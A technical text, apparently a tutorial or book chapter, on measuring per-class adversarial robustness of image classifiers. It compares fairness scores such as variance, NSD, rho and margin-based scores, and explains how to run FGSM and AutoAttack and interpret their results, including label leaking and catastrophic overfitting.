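
Boqi Li and Weiwei Liu, who proposed worst-class adversarial training (WAT) in *WAT*, noticed that ranking methods by variance can put a strange choice first. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five methods and attacked each network with CW. Cost-sensitive learning is the class-weighting approach of Benz and colleagues, and FRL appears once with class weights alone and once with both class weights and class budgets. The NSD column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from the average and the variance.

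| Method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Variance | NSD | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.38 | 24.1 | 0.0269 | 0.326 | 0 |
| FRL, weights | 47.80 | 27.8 | 0.0215 | 0.307 | 0.102 |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 47.45 | 28.1 | 0.0172 | 0.276 | 0.108 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.60 | 31.3 | 0.0027 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| WAT | 47.57 | 33.3 | 0.0147 | 0.255 | 0.326 |

Cost-sensitive learning has by far the lowest variance. Its standard deviation is √0.0027, or 5.2 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for WAT and 16.4 for TRADES. Dividing by the average narrows its lead, but its NSD of 0.125 is still less than half of WAT's 0.255. However, WAT has the highest worst-class accuracy, by two points.

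WAT is the more defensible of the two winners because it has both higher worst-class accuracy and higher average accuracy. The nine other classes average 49.2% with WAT and 42.7% with cost-sensitive learning. Someone would choose cost-sensitive learning here only if they valued equality for its own sake, even when it hurts the weakest class. The usual arguments for robust fairness give no reason to value equality in that way.

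This example also shows that the NSD can favour a network that is worse both on average and in its worst class, even though the NSD takes the average into account. The NSD is just less likely to do this than the variance.

### Pricing the worst class against the average

Li and Liu wanted a score for the trade-off between the two accuracies. When they tripled the weight of the weakest class in TRADES, worst-class accuracy rose by 23.1% while the average fell by 0.09%, but a further increase in the weight lowered both. Their score, ρ, compares a modified training method with a baseline. If the baseline has worst-class accuracy w and average a, and the modified method has w′ and a′, then

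ρ = (w′ − w)/w − (a − a′)/a

The first term is the relative gain of the worst class, and the second is the relative loss on average. For WAT, with TRADES as the baseline, the worst class gains 9.2/24.1, or 38.2%, and the average falls by 2.81/50.38, or 5.6%, so ρ is 0.326. Cost-sensitive learning gains 29.9% on the worst class and loses 17.4% on average, so its ρ is 0.124.

Li and Liu consider ρ more reasonable than variance because it takes both accuracies into account. It does rank the two methods sensibly, but any score that rises with both accuracies would do the same. The harder cases are those where one method has the better worst class and the other has the better average, and there ρ depends on an exchange rate that nobody chose. The formula simplifies to

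ρ = w′/w + a′/a − 2

so one point of worst-class accuracy is worth as much as a/w points of average accuracy. With TRADES as the baseline, a/w is 50.38/24.1, or about 2.1. At that rate, cost-sensitive learning comes out ahead of FRL with weights and budgets, because its worst class is 3.2 points higher and its average 5.85 points lower. If the baseline were FRL with weights alone, the rate would be 1.7 and the order would reverse, with ρ at −0.004 for cost-sensitive learning and 0.003 for the fuller version of FRL. The two networks would be the same as before.

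ρ becomes extreme when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is very low. On CIFAR-100, again under CW, TRADES has an average accuracy of 24.87% and a worst-class accuracy of 1%, while FRL with weights has 22.39% and 2%. The worst class gains one correctly classified image and the test set as a whole loses 248, yet ρ is 0.900, nearly three times the best value in the CIFAR-10 table. Without that one image, ρ would be −0.100. If the baseline's worst-class accuracy is zero, as in three of the four CIFAR-100 networks of Pethick and colleagues, ρ is undefined.

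ρ is calculated from only four accuracies, so a reader can check it. For WAT on a larger network and unaltered images, Li and Liu list 0.062, but the accuracies beside it give 0.134. The listed value matches the one for the smaller network, so it is probably a copying error. It makes their own method look worse.

### Scores from confidence margins

It is also possible to score each class without running an attack. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a method that needs only a network's outputs on artificial images. A generative model produces an image of a requested class y, and the classifier returns an output pₖ between 0 and 1 for each class k. The image then receives the score

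g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_y(x) − the highest pₖ(x) with k ≠ y, 0 )

The constant √(π/2) is about 1.253. A misclassified image scores 0, and a correctly classified one scores higher when the gap between the true class and the next-highest class is larger. Li and colleagues interpret g as a certified lower bound on the size of the smallest change that would cause an error. They measure that size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, rather than the ℓ∞ limit usual in robust-fairness papers. The GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated images, and their experiments use 500 of these.

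This is about 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images. It also works on systems whose parameters are secret. Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all six had lower scores for faces with glasses. They checked the result for one service with Square Attack, which needs only a system's outputs. Accuracy under that attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without.

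*GF-Score*, which appeared in April 2026, averages g separately for each class. Its researchers did this for 22 networks from RobustBench, 17 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Writing Ωₖ for the mean score of class k and Ω̄ for the mean over classes, they summarise the results with four measures:

- the range, max Ωₖ − min Ωₖ
- the normalised Gini coefficient, ( the sum over all i and j of |Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ| ) / (2K²Ω̄)
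- the minimum, min Ωₖ
- a penalised mean, Ω̄ − λ · range, with λ = 0.5

The range and the minimum correspond to the best-to-worst gap and worst-class accuracy. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures differences relative to the mean, much like the NSD. A Gini coefficient of 0.15 means that two classes picked at random differ on average by 30% of the mean. The penalised mean depends on λ, and at λ = 0.5 all five ImageNet networks score below zero.

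Cats have the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs have the lowest in the other four. This agrees with the attack-based studies, which used a different method and different images. The scores are average distances, so a cat score of 0.218 does not mean that the network protects 21.8% of cats, and two networks with the same score can have different robust accuracies at any given budget.

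### Are more robust networks less even?

*GF-Score* also reports that more robust networks have larger differences between classes. Its main evidence is the range. For example, of the networks from the RobustBench list, Wu2020 has a mean score of 0.105 and a range of 0.11, while Augustin2020 has a mean of 0.488 and a range of 0.43. Over all 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between the mean and the range, calculated from the published scores, is 0.90. It would be 1 if the two rankings were identical.

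The Gini coefficient gives the opposite result. It is 0.194 for Wu2020 and 0.142 for Augustin2020, so by this measure Augustin2020 is more even. Across the 17 networks, the rank correlation between the Gini coefficient and the mean is −0.81. Whether more robust networks appear more or less even therefore depends on the measure. Doubling every class's score doubles the range but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, so networks with high scores tend to have large ranges even when the relative differences between their classes are no larger.

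Wu2020 does not seem to be the fairer network in any useful sense. Its best-protected classes, horses and trucks, score 0.158, which is lower than the 0.218 for Augustin2020's worst class, cats.

Which network counts as more robust also depends on the measure. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 73.66% for Wu2020 and 72.91% for Augustin2020, so Wu2020 is slightly ahead despite its much lower margin score. If RobustBench accuracy replaces the mean score, the rank correlations weaken to 0.60 with the range and −0.67 with the Gini coefficient, but still have opposite signs.

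### How much the margins can certify

The margin g depends on how a network converts logits into outputs, even when the conversion doesn't affect its predictions. The cat picture from the first section has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. On CIFAR-10, the uncalibrated scores use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts each logit z separately. The outputs for cat and dog are then 0.982 and 0.953, and g is 0.037. With softmax, the outputs are 0.72 and 0.27, and g is 0.57. The smallest change that would make the network misclassify the picture is the same with either function.

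This makes the word "certified" questionable. Dividing the logits by a very small temperature before the softmax pushes the highest output towards 1 and the others towards 0 without changing any prediction. The score of every correctly classified image then approaches 1.253. Li and colleagues left out networks with 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For such a network, every image has a misclassified version within a distance of 0.5, so a score near 1.253 cannot be a lower bound on that distance. Their theorem sets no condition on the temperature that would rule this out. Bounds of this kind normally apply to outputs averaged over random noise, as in randomized smoothing, whereas g uses the output for one image.

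In their own test on 20 generated images, the scores stayed below the distances at which a CW attack succeeded. That is encouraging for the network and temperature they used, but a comparison with an attack is not a proof. The per-class scores have the same problem. They are best understood as a low-compute measure of how confidently a network classifies each class, and that confidence often goes along with robustness.

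Both papers adjust the temperature to make the scores more useful for ranking networks. Li and colleagues also change the output function, and they choose the temperature whose ranking best matches the distances found by the CW attack. One network's score rose from 0.507 to 1.216. To avoid attacks altogether, *GF-Score* uses the temperature at which the scores best match accuracy on unaltered images. Augustin2020's score fell from 0.488 to 0.304 and Wu2020's rose from 0.105 to 0.173, which cut the ratio between them from 4.6 to 1.8.

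They report that this adjustment raised the rank correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 to 0.87. Their published scores give 0.66 without the adjustment but only about 0.52 with it, so the scores do not support the claimed improvement.

The generated images are another source of error. Each class's score depends on the generator producing accurate images of that class. If it draws cars clearly and cats badly, cats will score low for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on generated images, and all 17 CIFAR-10 networks were between 5 and 14 points more accurate on them than on the real test set. The networks' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of images. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 images per class, *GF-Score* gives a 95% bound of ±0.069 on each class's score, which is larger than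 Wu2020's score for dogs, 0.047.

### What to report together

The full list of per-class robust accuracies, with the attack named, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to compute every attack-based score in this section, but they can't recover the list from those scores. The list has ten numbers per network for CIFAR-10, and it fits in a supplementary file for datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

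The main results should report worst-class accuracy and average accuracy side by side, for the same network under the same attack. With many classes, worst-10% accuracy should replace the minimum or be reported with it. If one network scores higher on both measures, as WAT did against cost-sensitive learning, a better variance or NSD is a poor reason to rank the other network first. If each network scores higher on one measure, there is a trade-off, and ρ resolves it only by applying whatever relative weights the baseline implies. Stating the trade-off directly is more informative, for example as 3.2 points more for the worst class and 5.85 points less on average.

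The NSD is a reasonable third number. Zhao and colleagues report it with the other two, and so does *FERD*. It includes the classes between the best and the worst, so it can show when a method has raised the minimum without improving the second- and third-weakest classes. The gap and the variance add little once these three are available. Margin-based scores can help find weak classes when an attack takes too much computation or the network's parameters are secret, but they should not appear in the same column as robust accuracies, since they measure a different quantity on different images.

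## Running FGSM and reading its result

FGSM needs less computation than any other attack commonly used to measure per-class robust accuracy. Its single step would be the best possible one if the loss were linear in the input, but this assumption does not hold for neural networks. A low FGSM score is therefore much stronger evidence that a class is vulnerable than a high score is that the class is robust.

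### Why the step follows the sign

Suppose an image has n values, and write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th value. If the loss is linear in the image, a change δ raises it by exactly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can set each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, and no other change within the budget can raise it further. Doing this for all values at once gives the FGSM formula:

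x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM changes a pixel value that hardly affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly. Under an ℓ∞ limit this doesn't weaken the attack, because changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

As an example, take a classifier that tells cats from dogs using four pixel values between 0 and 1. It computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 4x₄ − 0.2

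and answers "cat" if s is positive, with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A cat picture with the values (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40. The gradient of the loss is (−1.00, 0.66, −0.33, 1.33). With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore lowers the first and third values and raises the second and fourth. The new picture, (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3), has a score of −0.3 and a loss of 0.85, and the classifier answers "dog".

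The four changes together lowered the score by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4), or 1. The direction of each change matters, because only two of the 16 ways to move every value up or down by 0.1 change the answer. With a budget below 0.07, no change could move the answer from cat to dog, so for this classifier a failed FGSM attack would prove that the picture is robust at that budget.

The score in the example is linear in the image, and the loss rises whenever the score falls, so the same step is still the best one even though the loss is not strictly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for this kind of classifier, called logistic regression. Their classifier separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised to 99%. With three or more classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact even for a linear classifier, because the gradient mixes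 the directions towards several wrong classes, and the mixture may not be the best direction towards any of them.

### How one step can miss

A neural network's loss is a nonlinear function of the image, and FGSM tests only one point. Two small examples show what can go wrong. Both measure changes in units of 1/255, so the budget is 8. Both also use the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The network misclassifies the image when the margin is negative.

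In one example, a single pixel value matters, and changing it by δ gives a margin of

m(δ) = 1 − 0.6δ + 0.06δ²

The margin falls as δ rises from zero, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the margin is 0.04 and the network is still correct. But any δ between 2.2 and 7.8 would have caused an error. PGD with steps of 2 finds an error at its second step, where δ = 4 and the margin is −0.44.

A shorter step would have avoided that miss, but it doesn't help when the direction itself is wrong. Suppose two values matter, and changing them by a and b gives

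m(a, b) = 1 − 0.08a − 0.01b + 0.01ab

At the original image, raising either a or b lowers the margin. FGSM therefore raises both by 8, but this only reduces the margin from 1 to 0.92, because raising b increases the margin once a exceeds 1. Raising a by 8 and lowering b by 8 would cause an error, with a margin of −0.2. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it starts lowering b at its second step and reaches an error at its fifth.

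Real networks also curve in this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that they are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. It presents this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that largely linear behaviour causes adversarial examples. FGSM can still succeed on a curved loss, as long as the curvature doesn't cancel the increase in loss.

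Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recorded misses of this kind on ImageNet. They used a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. An undefended network had 27.2% accuracy when the step was 8/255 and 29.5% when it was 16/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. On more than 1,000 of the 50,000 test images, the shorter step must have caused an error that the longer one did not.

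### The procedure for each class

To compute per-class accuracy under FGSM, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode and classify the unaltered images.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the true labels, and its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
3. Add ε times the sign of the gradient, and clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify the altered images.
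5. For each true class, count the images that the network classified correctly both times, and divide by the number of images in the class.

Some programs score the network only on the altered images. If the network misclassifies an original image but classifies the altered version correctly, these programs count the image as robust, even though an attacker could get a wrong classification by leaving it unaltered.

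Evaluation mode matters because many networks normalise their internal values. In training mode they use the statistics of the current batch, so the same cat image can get a different prediction in a batch of only cats than in a mixed one. In evaluation mode they use stored statistics, which must fit the weights being tested. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that copies of a network with weights averaged over training did no better than chance when their stored statistics were outdated.

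The most damaging mistake is probably applying ε on the wrong scale. Many networks first shift and rescale the pixel values, which for CIFAR-10 typically means dividing by about 0.25. If the program adds 8/255 after this step, the original pixels change by only about 2/255, and the network looks much more robust than it is. The ε values in older papers can also be on a different scale. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

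Published descriptions of the attack also vary. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as optional and omits the sign function from the formula. Someone who implemented that formula literally would barely change any pixel with a small gradient. Summing the loss over a batch gives the same result as averaging it, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient.

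FGSM needs one gradient per image, which takes a forward and a backward pass, and classifying the altered image takes another forward pass. 20-step PGD needs 20 gradients per image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) evaluated their networks using PGD with 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, or up to 500 gradients per image. For the CIFAR-10 test set, that is up to 5 million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. Grouping the results by class requires no extra passes through the network.

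### What a success and a failure prove

If FGSM or any other attack succeeds on an image, that image is vulnerable. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 26.7% accuracy under FGSM in its worst class. At least 733 of that class's 1,000 test images are therefore vulnerable, so the network's true worst-class robust accuracy is at most 26.7%.

When FGSM fails on an image, this shows only that the network classifies one particular altered version of that image correctly. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without any defence. Under FGSM it kept 18.6% accuracy on average and 9.0% in its worst class, but under PGD, CW and AutoAttack, with the same budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 0% in every class. FGSM therefore failed on 1,860 of the 10,000 test images, although each of them had an adversarial example within the budget.

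The misses were also uneven between networks. Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on an undefended MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, which kept an accuracy of 12.2% on average but only 0.9% in its worst class. The ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under FGSM was ten times as high, a lead of 8.1 points. That is about as large as the 8.5-point gain that Pethick and colleagues achieved under PGD with a method designed to improve worst-class robustness. But both networks have a true worst-class robust accuracy of zero, so the ResNet-18's entire lead comes from FGSM's misses.

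On CIFAR-100, the two undefended networks had average accuracies of 8.0% and 6.0% under FGSM, but 0% accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes. FGSM happened to give the correct result for those classes. An evaluator who ran only FGSM could be sure of the zeros but could not tell that the averages were wrong.

### Label leaking

FGSM is even less reliable for testing networks trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way and then attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on the unaltered images to 88.7% on the attacked ones.

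They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, whose changes are more varied, or a one-step attack that does not use the true label. Label leaking can also be too small to notice. They found that the handwritten-digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels on a test set of 10,000 images.

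For evaluation, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the gradient with the network's predicted label, but this leaves most of the problem in place. If the network already classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true one, so the attack produces the same altered image as before. The advice makes a difference only for images that the network misclassifies before the attack, which the procedure above already counts as failures. A network that recognises FGSM's changes could therefore still score almost as well under the attack as without it.

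Avoiding the true label during training does not produce general robustness either. Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on the one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 74.5% under that attack and 3.0% under its many-step version.

An evaluator should compare each class's accuracy before and after the attack. If the program scores only the answers on altered images and a class's accuracy rises under attack, the network may be using the alteration to identify the class. An average over all classes can hide this when only a few are affected.

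### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is attractive because it needs little computation. Wong and colleagues showed that it can work, contrary to what researchers had believed for years, and identified how it fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with the 500-gradient version of PGD. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
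|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The networks at 0.00% became more robust to PGD early in training and then suddenly lost that robustness, which is why stopping early preserved some of it. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

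They suggested that random starts help because they make the training examples more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this and attributes the benefit to FGSM's linear approximation, which is more accurate for smaller changes. Starting at a random point and clipping the result to the budget makes the total change smaller on average. The table is consistent with this explanation. The network trained with a step of 16/255 collapsed, and a step that large always ends at the full budget in every pixel value, whatever the starting point. However, the same paper found that random starts fail at larger budgets, and in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) random starts only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

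Researchers are still working on the problem. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast training methods, calls it a central obstacle, and *SORA* (2026) reviews proposed remedies, including added noise and step sizes that adapt during training. The collapse does not happen in every setting. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that one-step training from scratch left almost no robustness to PGD at ε = 8, while fine-tuning a small part of an already trained network remained stable at that budget.

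Pan recorded a collapse in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Saving the network more often showed that the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse, from 73% to 80% in one run, so an ordinary training log would have shown no cause for concern. Three-step PGD also failed to detect the collapse, as accuracy under it rose to 86%.

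Whether training collapses can also depend on chance. Pan ran one otherwise strong training method four times, changing only the random seed, and two of the runs collapsed. Those two networks scored about 25% under 50-step PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack, so even a long PGD attack overstated their remaining robustness.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM finished with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under both PGD and AutoAttack. They compare such a network to one with a backdoor, which responds to a planted signal in the image. On their account, the FGSM change contains a signal for the true class and the collapsed network has learned to use it, which would make the collapse closely related to label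 leaking. However, they also found that the changes for different classes became hard to tell apart after the collapse, so any such signal must lie in a part of the change that this measurement does not capture.

Another early sign of trouble takes almost no extra computation to detect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, shortly before a collapse, the one-step attack begins to *lower* the loss on a few training images. The trainer can check for this by comparing the loss before and after the attack.

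A complete collapse reduces every class's robust accuracy to zero, but less is known about which classes fail first. Pan found that the images lost earliest tended to have the smallest margins before the collapse. This suggests that weak classes would fail before strong ones, but Pan did not group the images by class. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance* (2024) reports results by class for one-step training with a safeguard against collapse. It finds the familiar gaps between classes, and classes with higher accuracy on unaltered training images also tend to be more robust.

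### When FGSM is still useful

FGSM works well as a quick check. If it alone pushes a class below its claimed robust accuracy, no further attack is needed to refute the claim. It can also expose bugs in the evaluator's code. Zhao and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 fell below 20% accuracy under FGSM, so code that leaves a similar network at 80% probably has the wrong scale for ε or computes the gradient incorrectly.

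FGSM is also reasonable to use for comparison with older papers, since some of them report little else. The comparison requires the same perturbation budget, preprocessing and starting point. The new paper should also report a stronger attack's result alongside the FGSM result, because otherwise readers cannot tell a robust network from one that has only learned to resist a single-step attack.

Finally, comparing FGSM with PGD can reveal misleading gradients. PGD should defeat nearly every image that FGSM defeats, so if FGSM defeats more, something is wrong with the gradients or the PGD settings. It is normal for PGD to defeat more images, and Pan saw differences of 15 points in healthy training runs. Pan calls a drop in accuracy a collapse only if accuracy under 10-step PGD falls by more than 30 points in one pass through the training data and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy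 under FGSM remains above 30%. Published papers rarely include this training record, but a final network with more than 30% accuracy under FGSM and less than 10% under PGD should raise the same suspicion.

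## Running AutoAttack class by class

With PGD, the evaluator must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can make every class look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

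### APGD and its automatic step size

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a longer attack is not necessarily stronger.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, or 16/255 for the usual budget, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a check if either of these conditions holds:

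- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the altered image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step size at each of the first five checks, the step size falls to 0.5/255 by iteration 80. The early iterations therefore search the whole permitted region, and the later ones refine the best result.

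Each step also keeps some of the previous movement, which is called momentum. With η as the current step size and Π as in the PGD formula, the update is

z = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average improvement was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the best. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss had a larger effect, lowering the average under APGD to 48.53%.

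### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 200 changes neither its predictions nor its true robust accuracy. But the logits for the cat picture from the first section change from 4, 3 and 0 to 800, 600 and 0, and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In the number format that most networks use, this rounds to zero, and the probability of "cat" rounds to one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

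Croce and Hein found this problem in a network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with the targeted version of Croce and Hein's new loss reduced accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the true class's logit and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on are the logits from highest to lowest, then

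DLR = −( z_y − the highest zᵢ with i ≠ y ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. Dividing it by another difference of logits cancels the logits' scale. The table shows this for the cat picture, again ignoring the other seven classes.

| Logits for cat, dog, ship | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 0 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
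| 40, 30, 0 (multiplied by 10) | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.25 |
| 9, 8, 5 (5 added to each) | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3.2, 3.6, 0 (after an attack) | 0.93 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the image, as in the last row.

AutoAttack's second attack, APGD-T, uses a targeted form of this loss that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

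If a fourth class, truck, has a logit of −1, the loss for the target "dog" is −(4 − 3)/(4 + 0.5), or −0.22. Multiplying all four logits by 10 leaves it at −0.22. The denominator includes the fourth logit because of targets like "ship", which has the third-highest logit. With the original denominator, the loss for "ship" would be −(4 − 0)/(4 − 0), or −1. It would stay at −1 under any small change to the image, so its gradient would again be zero.

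APGD-T targets, in turn, the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD with the DLR loss in 35 of 36 cases, even though the untargeted attack had five random starts. For one network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under APGD-T. An untargeted attack can probably get stuck moving toward one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach.

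### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if that change is within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves to the nearest point on that boundary, and pulls the result back towards the original image.

The four-pixel classifier in the previous section has a flat boundary, so a single calculation finds the smallest change that reaches it, 0.07 per pixel. A real network's boundary is curved, so FAB has to repeat the calculation. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, FAB-T, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation and memory on datasets with many classes.

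Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the network's output, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search continues. It is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks, but it can succeed when gradients are zero or misleading.

| Attack | What it searches for | Target classes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | High cross-entropy loss | None | 100 steps |
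| APGD-T | High targeted DLR loss | 9 | 100 steps per target |
| FAB-T | The smallest change that causes an error | 9 | 100 steps per target |
| Square Attack | An error, by random changes | None | 5,000 queries |

An evaluator should check these settings in the software, because other implementations can differ. For example, the Torchattacks library includes a version of APGD that defaults to 10 steps.

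### From four attacks to class accuracies

AutoAttack first removes the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. It then runs the four attacks in the order shown, and each attack works only on the images that survived the previous ones. Consider ten test images, five cats and five cars, with these invented results:

| Stage | Images attacked | Cats still correct | Cars still correct | Average accuracy |
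|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4 | 5 | 90% |
| APGD-CE | 9 | 3 | 4 | 70% |
| APGD-T | 7 | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| FAB-T | 6 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Square Attack | 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% |

Robust accuracy is 1/5, or 20%, for cats and 3/5, or 60%, for cars, so worst-class robust accuracy is 20%. If the evaluator had stopped after APGD-CE, the scores would have been 60% for cats and 80% for cars, and the gap between the classes would have been 20 percentage points instead of 40.

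Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks doesn't affect the final scores, since an image fails if any attack defeats it. The order does affect how much each attack seems to contribute. Square Attack defeats only one image in the table, but it might have defeated several more if it had run first.

The evaluator must combine the attacks' results for each image before computing class accuracies. Suppose the evaluator runs APGD-T and Square Attack separately on all the images. APGD-T defeats the second and third cats, and Square Attack defeats the second and fourth. Cat accuracy is 40% under either attack, so taking the lower score still gives 40%. But only one cat withstands both attacks, so the correct figure is 20%.

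AutoAttack prints the average accuracy and returns the altered images. To get class accuracies, the evaluator can classify those images again and count the correct answers for each true class. RobustBench's evaluation function is less convenient because it returns only the accuracy without an attack and the average robust accuracy. Recording which attack succeeded on each image is also useful, because AutoAttack's main warning sign uses an average.

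That warning appears when Square Attack lowers average robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks did. Croce and colleagues added it because a search without gradients should not normally do better than attacks that use them. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.2 points is 20 images. If all 20 belonged to one class, that class would lose 2 points on CIFAR-10 or 20 points on CIFAR-100 without triggering the warning. This may be unlikely, but the evaluator can easily check for it by counting Square Attack's successes in each class.

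### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that do not use randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a much longer attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

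The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, with all values in percent. Two of them, by Mądry and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), had already withstood many independent tests. The other three are by Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Claimed | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
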